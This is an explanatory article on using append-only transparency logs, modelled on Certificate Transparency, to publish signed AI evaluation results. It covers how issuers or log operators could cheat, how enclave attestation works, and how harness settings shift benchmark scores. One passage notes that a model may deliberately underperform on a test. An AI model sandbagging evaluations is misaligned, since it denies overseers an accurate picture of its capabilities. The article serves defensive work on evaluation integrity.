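# Append-only transparency logs for publishing signed AI evaluation results

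## What can go wrong when evaluation results are published

An append-only transparency log is a public list of records whose operator can add new records but cannot alter or remove earlier ones without leaving evidence that readers can find. Certificate Transparency, the best-known example, uses such logs to catch wrongly issued website certificates. These logs could also hold the results of AI evaluations, the tests that developers and governments use to try to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. A log matters most when the test is confidential. A developer will not share its model with a foreign government, and the government will not share its test questions. They publish only a signed result, and everyone else has to judge the model from that.

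### An example with three states

Suppose a laboratory in State A has trained a powerful model. State A has agreed with its rival, State B, that no such model goes into wide use if it is too good at breaking into computers. The agreed test has 100 hacking tasks, and a model that solves more than 20 fails. The laboratory supplies the model and State B's evaluation institute supplies the tasks, both in encrypted form, to a protected machine in State A. The institute then signs and publishes a statement, dated 3 March, that this model solved 12 of the 100 tasks when tested in this way. The institute is the issuer, meaning the party that signs a statement and, where a log exists, submits it. State C, which took no part in the test, has to decide whether to allow the model in its hospitals and ministries with only the statement as evidence.

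Something close to this already happens between allies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, made by the American company OpenAI, before its release, according to a letter from the institute's director described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This access is voluntary and can lapse. The same article cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep newer models from the British until US authorities had tested them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that a British minister later said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Governments without such access are in State C's position.

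One of State C's three worries is that the institute withheld a bad result. The institute may have run the test three times, with different prompts and tools, and seen the model solve 31, 24 and 12 tasks. It could then publish only the 12 without saying anything false.

The date on a statement can also be false. The agreement requires the test to come before the model's release, which was on 10 March. The institute may have run the test on 20 March and dated the statement 3 March. An issuer could also make an old result look recent by giving it a new date, even though the laboratory has since seen the test tasks and trained on them.

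Finally, the institute could send different results to different governments. It could send State C the score of 12 and send State D, an ally it would like to see ban the model, a signed statement that the same model solved 31. Neither government would notice unless they compared what they received.

Evaluation results are commonly withheld, often for a respectable reason. AISI has written that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. In June 2026, the US administration stopped the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main testing body, from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said that testing continued. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center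 for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still described a centre that had stopped publishing research. Outsiders cannot tell how many results have gone unpublished since the halt.

An earlier American report may have been withheld for political reasons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a red-teaming exercise, in which invited experts attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses, but never published the completed report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report was never published, but only hints at the motive.

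### What signatures and enclaves establish

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The SHA-256 function, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Publishing a hash therefore commits the publisher to a file's contents without revealing them, if they are hard to guess. A score on a test of 100 tasks has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash all of them and see which one matches.

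The institute keeps a private key *sk* secret and publishes the matching public key *pk*. It signs a message *m* by computing a digital signature *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*), which should return true only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message.

A valid signature resolves none of State C's worries, because the check uses only those three inputs. Nothing in *pk*, *m* or *σ* depends on what else the institute signed, so the check comes out the same whether the 12 was the only result or the best of three. The date is part of *m*, and the institute can write any date there. The check on State C's copy also does not use State D's copy.

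An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a region of a processor that hardware isolation and memory encryption separate from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. When software loads into the enclave, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. The hardware can then sign a statement of that measurement, called an attestation, with a key that should never leave the chip. In the example, both sides read the evaluation program in advance, compute its measurement, and send in the model and the tasks only after the attestation shows the same measurement.

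That program includes the release code, which determines what leaves the enclave and in what form. It might output only a pass or fail, or only the score and a hash of the model. The laboratory has reason to keep this output small, since every extra bit could leak information about its weights.

Attestation stops the institute from simply inventing the number 12, because State C can check that a known program produced it from a model with a known hash. The three faults are still possible. Whoever controls the machine can run the program three times and discard two of the outputs. An enclave may also have to take the time from the host machine, so its operator could backdate a result. The institute can also run the program twice and send one genuine, attested output to State C and the other to State D.

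Attestation also has gaps. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, a 2024 paper on enclaves, points out that attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws or backdoors. The hardware is even harder to check, because there appears to be no scalable way to confirm that a chip matches its published design.

### Where proposals for AI agreements put attested evaluation

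Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. They consider three policy goals: locating the computers used for AI, verifying that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and verifying that model evaluations are authentic. They say an authentic evaluation requires confidence that the model tested is the model of interest, as well as protection for both sides' secrets. An enclave hashes the model's code and weights and signs the hash with the chip's private key. An inspector then compares that hash with one made in the same way where the model is deployed.

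They judge these methods "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations" and estimate that the check that two models are the same is one to four years from being ready. They doubt the hardware, because they assume a well-resourced state as the adversary and AI chips have not been tested enough to justify confidence against one. Their second doubt, which no hardware would resolve, is that a developer or the model itself may deliberately underperform, and that evaluators may fail to elicit the model's full capabilities.

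Later work gives attested evaluation much the same role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), breaks verification into subgoals and places evaluation results under checking that declared models, data and code have the required properties. Chips would sign certificates of what they ran. The paper also suggests a way to address withheld results. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, might force the chip to certify everything it runs, so that the owner could neither delete a certificate nor avoid making one. If that worked, State B would know about all three runs. But the idea is only an outline, and the paper expects current chips to be hackable, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this type. AISI has at least tried confidential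 evaluation in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates enclaves on AI chips as needing research and development before governments could rely on them. The main problem it identifies is that the implementations it reviews protect only work that runs on a single chip. NVIDIA had said a later generation would remove this limit, and the limit may not apply to the newest hardware.

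These proposals mostly concern two parties, which Baker and colleagues call the Prover and the Verifier. Even the two-party case is unresolved. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods, does not cover how the United States and China would confirm each other's domestic enforcement. State C is neither Prover nor Verifier, and it receives only a file, whereas State B's inspectors may have read the code and stood next to the machine.

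### Who might cheat

Adding a log means its operator could also misbehave. The table lists the possible ways to cheat, assuming the institute is the issuer.

| Who cheats | What they can do | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer alone | Publish one run out of several; write a false date; send different statements to different governments | A favour from State A, or a weapon against it; cover for a late test |
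| Operator alone | Refuse or delay an entry; drop an old one; show State C a different log from the one State D sees | A say over which results count; reward from a state that wants an entry gone |
| Issuer and operator together | Slip in an entry late and give it an early date; prepare a separate log for each audience | A backdated or two-faced result that comes with the log's own endorsement |
| Both states together | Agree on what to test, what to bury and what to publish, and control the log too if it is theirs | Freedom to deploy a model that failed while third states believe it passed |

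The operator can hide a statement but cannot forge one, because it does not hold the institute's private key. State A's laboratory can prevent a result without any key, because the machine is in its building. If the score is heading for 31, the laboratory can cut the power and blame a fault, leaving the institute with no result to sign.

The last row of the table is the hardest case to handle. Rivalry between States A and B ordinarily protects State C. State B wants to find faults in State A's model and State A wants it not to, so a result that both accept carries some weight. But if each has a model that fails the test and neither wants to stop, each can pass the other's model, and State C loses the only party with a reason to expose a failure. A log that the two states run jointly adds little in that case, because they control both what goes in and what readers see.

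### Preventing, detecting and proving

Preventing a fault means making it impossible. An enclave, for example, prevents the laboratory from editing the score as long as the enclave's hardware is secure. Detecting a fault doesn't stop it from happening, but lets a reader who checks find a trace of it. Proving a fault to others requires evidence that would convince someone who trusts neither the accuser nor the accused.

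The example shows the difference between detecting a problem and being able to prove it. If States C and D compare their copies, they have two statements about the same test, one with 12 and one with 31, both signed by the institute. That is proof, because only someone with the institute's key could have signed them, and the institute's only defence is to claim that someone stole the key. If State C instead hears from a disgruntled employee that the institute ran the test three times, it has more or less detected the withheld results, but it has only a rumour to show State D.

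*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines SCITT, the internet standard for logs of signed statements, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9943. The standard aims at detection and proof. "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable," they write. The standard leaves consequences such as liability and damage to reputation to each application. It covers software supply chains, but its design does not depend on what the statements contain.

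The standard acknowledges all three faults. Issuers can register some statements and withhold others. The standard advises readers to reject any statement without a receipt, which is the log's signed proof that it contains the entry. State C would then reject an unregistered statement that the institute sent it privately, but the rule does nothing about a score of 31 that the institute showed to nobody. Issuers also sign statements before submitting them, so readers cannot assume that the order of entries matches the order of signing. A log helps most against equivocation, the standard's term for conflicting versions of the log itself, because an operator that signs two incompatible histories has produced the evidence against itself. Someone still has to compare the two histories. Later designs give this job to witnesses, independent parties who countersign the state of the log.

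A logged evaluation result can still be false. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves only that the issuer made the statement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) criticizes schemes that record AI models and their outputs on blockchains for the same reason, and finds a considerable gap between such records and any assurance that a model deserves trust.

### Whether anyone runs such a log

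No state or evaluation institute appears to run an append-only log of AI evaluation results, although a search of preprints and the web could miss a small or internal one. AISI lists its publications as dated posts on its own website, and it controls both the posts and the dates.

The nearest thing to a common public record is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a research project that gathers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models into one searchable structure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party has reported a result, so readers usually have no second figure to compare. Where several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The project helps readers interpret published results, but it cannot list results that developers and testers chose not to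 publish. Few readers would know that a result was missing, because pre-registration, the practice of announcing a study before running it, is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026).

*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposed that national governments keep central databases of frontier models, to which developers would report before release. A third state would have to trust the single authority that kept each database.

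*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes the closest design, for AI systems that score grant applications. It would have an enclave produce an attested bundle for each decision and write it to a log modelled on Certificate Transparency. Anyone with the bundle and the reference data could check that the attestation is genuine, that the approved model and instructions were loaded, that the system received the right application, that the output is unaltered, and that the timestamp comes from a trusted authority. These checks cover only a bundle the reader already has, so they would not reveal a second bundle that was never logged.

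## How an append-only log works, and how Certificate Transparency uses one

The grant-scoring design takes its log from Certificate Transparency, and a log of AI evaluation results would probably do the same. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified the original system and is known as RFC 6962, its number in the internet's series of technical documents. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) is its successor, RFC 9162. The logs that browsers accept today follow the 2013 document or a newer variant of it, but both RFCs specify the same tree of hashes.

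### Building the tree

Suppose the log holds seven statements, numbered 0 to 6, and the institute's score of 12 is entry 3. The operator needs one short value that changes if anyone alters, removes or reorders an entry. A hash of the whole file would work, but a reader would then need every entry to check one. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs.

Write H for the SHA-256 function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. The operator puts a byte with the value 0 in front of each entry and hashes the result, which gives a leaf hash, H(0x00 ‖ entry). To combine two hashes, the operator puts a byte with the value 1 in front of the pair and hashes again, which gives a node hash, H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right). Repeating this leaves a single hash at the top, the root. In the example used in both RFCs, with their letters for the hashes, the tree looks like this:

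```
               root
             /      \
           /          \
         k              l
       /   \          /   \
      g     h        i     \
     / \   / \      / \     \
    a   b c   d    e   f     j
    0   1 2   3    4   5     6
```

Seven is not a power of two, so the tree is lopsided. Each list of *n* entries splits at the largest power of two smaller than *n*. For seven entries that is four, so entries 0 to 3 go under k and entries 4 to 6 go under l. Those last three split into two and one, which puts j, the leaf hash of entry 6, directly under l. The shape depends only on the number of entries, so two people with the same list always compute the same root.

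The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 ensure that a root matches only one list. Without them, the root above would also be the root of a list with two entries, the 64-byte strings g ‖ h and i ‖ j. An operator could publish the root of seven statements and later claim that it had logged two meaningless strings. A signed count of the entries would expose this particular swap, but the prefixes prevent all swaps of this kind, because a leaf hash and a node hash never come from the same input.

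The operator then signs the root with the number of entries and the time. The result is the checkpoint, which Certificate Transparency calls a signed tree head, and it commits the operator to the whole list. Each checkpoint must have a later time than the one before. If no new entries arrive, the operator signs the same root again with a new time, so that readers can always get a recent checkpoint. Version 2.0 also limits how many checkpoints an operator may issue in a given period, because an operator that signed a new checkpoint for every request could use them to recognise individual readers. That would matter if State A ran the log and wanted to know which governments were checking its log.

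### Checking that an entry is in the log

State C has the institute's statement and a checkpoint for seven entries. To check that the statement is entry 3, it needs only three more hashes, the inclusion proof [c, g, l]. It computes the leaf hash d from its own copy of the statement and works upwards:

```
d    = H(0x00 ‖ entry 3)
h    = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d)
k    = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h)
root = H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l)
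```

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the statement is in the log. A copy that differed by one character would change d and therefore the root. To get a false copy accepted, the operator would need two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which is infeasible in practice.

State C uses the entry's number to decide on which side to put each hash. Three is 011 in binary, and State C reads the digits from right to left. A 1 means that the hash from the proof goes on the left, as c and g do, and a 0 means that it goes on the right, as l does. Entry 6 is the last in the tree and has no partner at the lowest level, so its proof skips that level and contains only [i, k]. Laurie and colleagues set out the procedure step by step in version 2.0, including a check that rejects any proof with too many or too few hashes for the size of the tree.

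### Checking that earlier entries are unchanged

An inclusion proof covers only one checkpoint. Suppose State C saved an earlier one, from when the log held only entries 0, 1 and 2. It now wants to know whether those three entries still stand, unaltered and in the same order, at the start of the seven. The consistency proof for this is [c, d, g, l], and State C uses it to compute both roots:

```
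old root = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ c)

h        = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d)
k        = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h)
new root = H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l)
```

State C uses the same g and c to calculate both roots, which lets it detect an operator that has changed an earlier entry. Suppose entry 1 was an embarrassing score and the operator replaced it after State C saved the earlier checkpoint. The new entry changes b, which changes g. No single value of g now produces both signed roots. If the operator sends the old g, State C gets the right old root and the wrong new one, and if it sends the new g, the reverse happens.

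The proof can be much shorter when the earlier tree was complete. The proof from four entries to seven is just [l], because the old root was k, which State C already has.

### How large the proofs are

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the longest inclusion proof. In a log with a million entries, an inclusion proof needs at most 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, that comes to 640 bytes. A consistency proof can need one more hash, for a total of 672 bytes. With a billion entries, the longest inclusion proof would be 960 bytes.

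A log of evaluation results would be far smaller than that. If the roughly 102,000 published results in *Evaluation Cards* were logged, each with its own entry, the log would need a proof of 17 hashes for each result. The institute could attach such a proof to every statement it sent, and State C could check the proof offline.

### Tiles

The proofs are small, but serving them used to be expensive. In the original design, the operator typically keeps the tree in a database and computes a separate answer for each request. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates and also runs logs, had an annual cloud bill approaching seven figures for its logs. Each six-month section of the log took up 7 to 10 terabytes. Readers who tried to download everything overloaded the database, and when operators limit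 the rate of requests to protect it, readers can download the log only slowly.

Newer logs publish the tree as tiles. Each tile is a file containing either 256 entries or 256 neighbouring hashes from one level of the tree. A reader can compute the eight levels above them from 256 hashes, since 2⁸ is 256, so the operator needs to publish only every eighth level. A log with a million entries needs three levels of hash tiles. Readers download the few tiles that contain the relevant hashes and assemble inclusion proofs themselves.

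The reader therefore downloads tens of kilobytes where the old design sent 640 bytes, but the benefit to the operator far outweighs this. A full tile never changes, because the log only grows, so the operator can keep it in ordinary file storage and let caches hand out copies. In the old design, each answer was computed for one certificate and was no use to a reader asking about another. Fixed files would also help rival states, since any of them could mirror the files and serve readers from its own copy.

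### DigiNotar and the origin of Certificate Transparency

A website certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain. A browser accepts it if the signature comes from a certificate authority it trusts. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and produced certificates for Google and many other sites. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The signatures were genuine, so most browsers accepted the certificates, and the domain owners had no public list where they could have spotted them.

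Certificate Transparency supplies that list. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* (September 2012), an early draft, already contained both kinds of proof, and RFC 6962 followed in June 2013. The log gives a domain's owner a chance to see a false certificate and have it revoked, but it does not stop a certificate authority from issuing one.

State C is in much the same position as a browser, because it receives a genuine signature on a statement it cannot check for itself. But a domain owner knows at once whether it asked for a certificate, and hardly anyone outside the test could tell that a score of 12 was false.

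### Who submits, and what the operator promises

Anyone may submit a certificate to a log, but the issuing certificate authority usually does. The operator must reject a certificate unless its chain of signatures leads back to an authority on the log's published list. This keeps out spam and ensures that every entry has an identifiable issuer. The operator must also store the whole chain, so an authority cannot escape blame by logging only part of it.

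The authority can submit a certificate before it exists by sending the operator a precertificate, a preliminary version that browsers cannot accept. Laurie and colleagues treat the precertificate as a binding statement of intent to issue the certificate, so wrongly issuing a precertificate counts as wrongly issuing the certificate itself.

The operator immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, conventionally 24 hours. The SCT contains the log's identity and the time in milliseconds, and its signature also covers the certificate. The certificate authority can then embed the SCT in the finished certificate, so that every browser that receives the certificate also receives the SCT.

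The operator gives a promise instead of an inclusion proof because updating and signing the tree takes time, and waiting for that would have delayed certificates. An evaluation institute that publishes only a few results a month could wait until its statement was in the tree and then send out the inclusion proof, which is how SCITT's receipts work.

The promise leaves a period in which a false certificate works but nobody can see it in the log. The 2013 specification put this period at one merge delay. In version 2.0, Laurie and colleagues doubled the figure, because an operator may also serve a checkpoint that is up to one merge delay old. With a merge delay of 24 hours, a false certificate could be in use for two days before monitors had any chance of finding it.

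### Why browsers' refusal makes issuers submit

Certificate authorities have little reason of their own to publish everything they sign. RFC 6962 gives them one by requiring browsers to reject any certificate that arrives without a valid promise. According to Certera, a certificate vendor, Google applied this requirement to Extended Validation certificates, which involve the strictest identity checks, from 2015 and to the other types by April 2018. Apple's requirement covers certificates issued from 15 October 2018, according to DigiCert (2018). Firefox also appears to enforce logging, judging by a forum post, Tong (2026), *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy*.

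Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* states that an unlogged certificate will fail to validate in Chrome, but it does not treat issuing one as misconduct. A website whose certificate fails loses its visitors and will buy its next certificate from another authority. Certificate authorities therefore submit their certificates to logs without a court or regulator requiring it.

State C could require proof that evaluation results were logged, as browsers do for certificates. Its health ministry could refuse to buy a model unless the developer supplies an evaluation result with a valid receipt from an approved log. A market regulator could set the same condition for selling the model, and a cloud company could set it for hosting. States A and B could also specify in their agreement that an unlogged result does not count as a test.

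None of these would have as much force as a browser's refusal. A handful of browsers carry most of the world's web traffic, they check every certificate automatically, and a site can replace a rejected certificate in minutes. State C may be a small market. If it turns down a leading model over a missing receipt, its hospitals go without that model, and there may be only two or three others of the same quality. A laboratory could easily ignore one ministry's refusal. Refusals would carry more weight if a group of third states agreed on the same rule, or if a large market adopted it.

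Even if everyone refused to accept unlogged scores, the institute could still keep its score of 31 to itself. A certificate is different because it is useless until someone shows it to a browser, so an authority gains nothing by hiding one meant for the public web.

The web has a similar gap, since an authority could leave certificates out of the logs if they were meant for software that does not check for promises. Google seems to be closing this gap through Chrome's programme for certificate authorities, which Certera reports requires them to log every precertificate and every final certificate in at least one log by 15 June 2026. An authority that hid a certificate would then risk removal from Chrome's list of trusted authorities. A similar rule for evaluations would have to require the institute to log every test it runs, and someone would need a way to detect unlogged tests.

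### The rules that Chrome and Apple apply now

Chrome and Apple both require promises from several logs, so that one dishonest operator cannot vouch for a certificate alone. The table compares Chrome's policy for promises embedded in certificates with the Apple policy in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*.

| | Chrome | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate valid for up to 180 days | Promises from 2 logs | Promises from 2 logs |
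| Certificate valid for longer | Promises from 3 logs | Promises from 3 logs (181 to 398 days) |
| Independence of operators | At least 2 different operators | At most 1 promise per operator counts on shorter certificates, and at most 2 on longer ones |

Apple's cap, like Chrome's minimum, prevents any single operator from supplying all the promises that a certificate needs. Android uses the same numbers as Chrome. When few organisations ran logs, Google required one of the promises to come from a log that Google operated. The *Chrome CT Policy Update* replaced this rule with a requirement that the promises come from two distinct operators, for certificates issued from 15 April 2022.

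States A and B could borrow the two-operator rule. A result would count only if it came with receipts from two logs, one run by each state, so the two rivals would have to cooperate to hide or backdate an entry. Someone would still have to decide which logs qualify. On the web, each browser maker decides for its own browser. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* reserves the right to remove a log "at any time, and for any reason". Apple also keeps the power to reject or retire logs, and it makes a newly accepted log wait at least 74 days before the log's promises count. Rival states would be unlikely to give one company or government that power.

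Chrome also stops enforcing the rule if it has not received an updated list of approved logs for 70 days. Otherwise an outdated browser would reject good certificates that rely on logs missing from its list. Google chose to let unlogged certificates through in that situation to keep websites working. State C might choose to keep enforcing the rule, because otherwise anyone who could block its updates for 70 days could switch off the check. It makes its decision only a few times a year, so it can wait until its list is current.

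### The move to static logs

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, proposed serving Certificate Transparency logs as tiles in 2023. Engineers call these static logs because the operator serves fixed files and computes nothing when a reader requests them. Chrome began taking applications from operators of static logs on 1 April 2025. It also required every certificate to have at least one promise from a log of the original type, because no static log had yet faced the load of a log that Chrome relied on (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*).

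By November 2025, Chrome had approved static logs from three operators, which used two different pieces of software between them, and many of the large monitors could read the new format. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, therefore proposed dropping the precaution, and Chrome's policy no longer lists it. Let's Encrypt planned to stop adding to its original logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down at the end of February 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists two static logs in production, Sycamore and Willow, and describes the older type as one the organisation "formerly" ran.

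The static logs that Let's Encrypt runs have no merge delay. The operator briefly holds each submission, adds a batch to the tree, and only then returns the signed promise, which now includes the entry's position. A reader can use the position to find the right tiles and check that the certificate is there. Chrome and Apple still allow static logs a delay of up to one minute. As DeBlasio explained, an operator could assign a position before it publishes the tile, and caches need time to pick up new files.

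MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* calls the change a step backward and says MerkleMap will not support the new format. It calculates that 20 terabytes of Amazon database storage costs only $27,600 a year, and that the whole database should cost no more than $100,000 to $200,000. If so, Let's Encrypt's bill came partly from how it ran its database. But Aas also pointed out that the database had trouble serving readers who wanted the whole log, which cheaper storage would not have fixed.

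The dispute over cost hardly matters for evaluation results, since even 100,000 entries would fit on a laptop. Static files would still be the better choice for a log shared by rivals. The operator needs less software, so suspicious governments have less to inspect, and the operator can wait until the entry is in the tree before signing the promise.

### Merkle tree certificates

A larger change is being prepared because signatures designed to withstand quantum computers are much longer than today's. Every promise contains a signature, which takes about 64 bytes with today's most compact methods but roughly 2,400 bytes with one common standardised quantum-resistant type. According to an IETF draft, a certificate with two or three promises, on top of the signatures it already needs, would become unwieldy. The logs would also grow, because each entry contains a public key and a signature.

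The draft proposes Merkle tree certificates, which combine issuing with logging. Each certificate authority keeps a log of everything it issues and signs the state of that log. Other parties check that the log is operating correctly and add their own signatures, and some may also keep a full copy. A certificate consists of the log entry, an inclusion proof and these signatures. A browser that already has recent information about the log can accept a shorter version without the signatures. The inclusion proof consists of hashes, so its size does not depend on the length of the signatures.

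Google plans to introduce these certificates in phases, according to SecurityBrief US. It intends to invite companies that already run approved Certificate Transparency logs to help start the system. Later it would add the Chrome Quantum-resistant Root Store, a separate list of trusted authorities that would operate alongside Chrome's existing list and accept only Merkle tree certificates.

The design is interesting for evaluation results because a statement is valid only if it has been logged. If State C accepted results only in this form, the institute could not privately send it a signed score, because State C would reject a score without an inclusion proof just as it would reject one without a signature. However, the institute would also operate its own log, so State C would depend heavily on the other parties that sign.

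### What the operator can still do

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often make one check on a log and believe that they have verified all of it. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is present, and a consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. An operator can pass both checks and still cause trouble.

The merge delay lets the operator favor someone by holding back an entry. Suppose State B submits the score of 31 on 9 March, the day before the laboratory releases its model. With a merge delay of 24 hours and a checkpoint that is a day old, the operator could hide the entry until 11 March without breaking a rule. A one-minute limit removes most of this freedom.

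Log operators need some right to refuse entries, if only to protect themselves from floods of junk. Apple lets them reject expired and revoked certificates, and version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency lets them temporarily reject valid submissions when they are under attack. For the issuer, a refusal is worse than a delay because it may leave no evidence. The operator signs nothing, so if the institute complains that the operator refused its score of 31, the operator can reply that it never received it. The practical remedy is to submit to several logs with different operators, but this fails if all the operators answer to the same government.

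**An operator can break a promise** by signing it and then never adding the entry. State C can catch this by asking for an inclusion proof once the merge delay has passed. If the entry is missing, the signed promise, a later checkpoint and the full list of entries together prove the breach to anyone, because the list produces the signed root but does not contain the entry. The breach goes unnoticed unless someone checks. Browsers do not check every promise, partly because the requests would reveal which sites their users visit (Sachde, 2024, *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing*). Sachde cites a log run by the certificate authority WoSign, whose misbehaviour came to light a year after it had issued the promise in question. Chrome has checked some promises since March 2021, according to Ristić (2022), *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*.

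Sachde suggests running the log itself in an enclave, so that only software with a known measurement can use the signing key. He also describes how an operator with its own hardware might get around this. The operator stops serving readers, submits an entry, collects the signed promise, restores the database to its earlier state and then reopens the log. The entry is now missing even though the approved software ran correctly, so the enclave would also have to protect the stored data against being rolled back.

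The operator can show a **split view** by keeping two trees. State C sees a tree in which entry 3 is the score of 12, and State D sees one in which entry 3 is the score of 31. Each government receives a signed checkpoint and a valid inclusion proof for its tree. As the log grows, the operator adds the same new entries to both trees, and each government's consistency proofs continue to work as long as the operator keeps showing it the same tree.

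States C and D can expose the deception by comparing checkpoints. If both checkpoints cover seven entries but have different roots, the two signatures prove that the operator showed them different logs. If the sizes differ, they can ask for a consistency proof between the checkpoints, which the operator will be unable to produce. In 2013 Laurie and colleagues expected readers to make such comparisons routinely, but left the method to a separate document. Version 2.0 does not define a method either, and concludes that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party.

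## Writing a log entry for an evaluation result

So far, entry 3 in the example log states only that the model solved 12 of 100 tasks. The tree of hashes keeps an entry unchanged but doesn't make it specific, so it would protect "the model is safe" just as well. The institute therefore has to write down exactly what it tested and how, because it or the laboratory can later reinterpret anything it leaves out.

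### What an entry needs to contain

| Field | Contents | What someone could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights | Test a weak model and release a stronger one |
| Test code | Hash of the program that runs the tasks | Run an easier version of the test |
| Test data | Hash of the tasks | Swap hard tasks for easy ones |
| Settings | Prompts, tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts, time and token limits, safety filters | Pick the settings that give a convenient score |
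| Scoring rule | How answers become a score, and what score is too high | Change the rule after seeing the answers |
| Measurement and attestation | Hash of the enclave's software, signed by the hardware | Invent the score |
| Outcome | The score, or a hash that commits the institute to it | Claim a different score later |
| Signers | The institute's signature, and the laboratory's if it agrees | Disown the result |
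| Registration number | Number of the log entry that announced the test | Pass off a lucky extra run as the planned test |
| Correction | Number and hash of any entry that this one replaces | Quietly swap an old score for a new one |

The model field should contain a hash of the model's weights, because a developer can change the model behind a product name at any time. A large model's weights fill many files, so the developer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a fixed order and hashes the list. This final hash changes if the developer compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so the entry should also say which version the institute tested.

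The attestation helps only if it covers the other fields. Enclave hardware lets a program add some data to an attestation before the hardware signs it, and the release code should use this to add a hash of the rest of the entry. Otherwise someone could attach a genuine attestation from one run to the score from another.

The laboratory's signature stops it from claiming later that the institute tested the wrong model. But the signature should be optional, because otherwise the laboratory could block an unfavorable score by refusing to sign.

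### How much the settings can change a score

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports two scores for one model on the same test, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, used two harnesses, or programs that show the model each task and carry out its actions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

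ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness, since the 62.7% came from maximum effort and the 99.9% from high effort. The gap is even wider with high effort on both harnesses. If a log entry gave only the model, the games and the score, any of these figures, from 17.5% to 99.9%, would be accurate.

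OpenAI had already complained about the harness's effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when allowed to keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show a gap in the same direction.

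Journalists then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the same comparison. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score with labels. The scoring rule needs a label too, because the percentages compare the number of actions the model took with a human baseline, rather than simply measuring the share of games solved.

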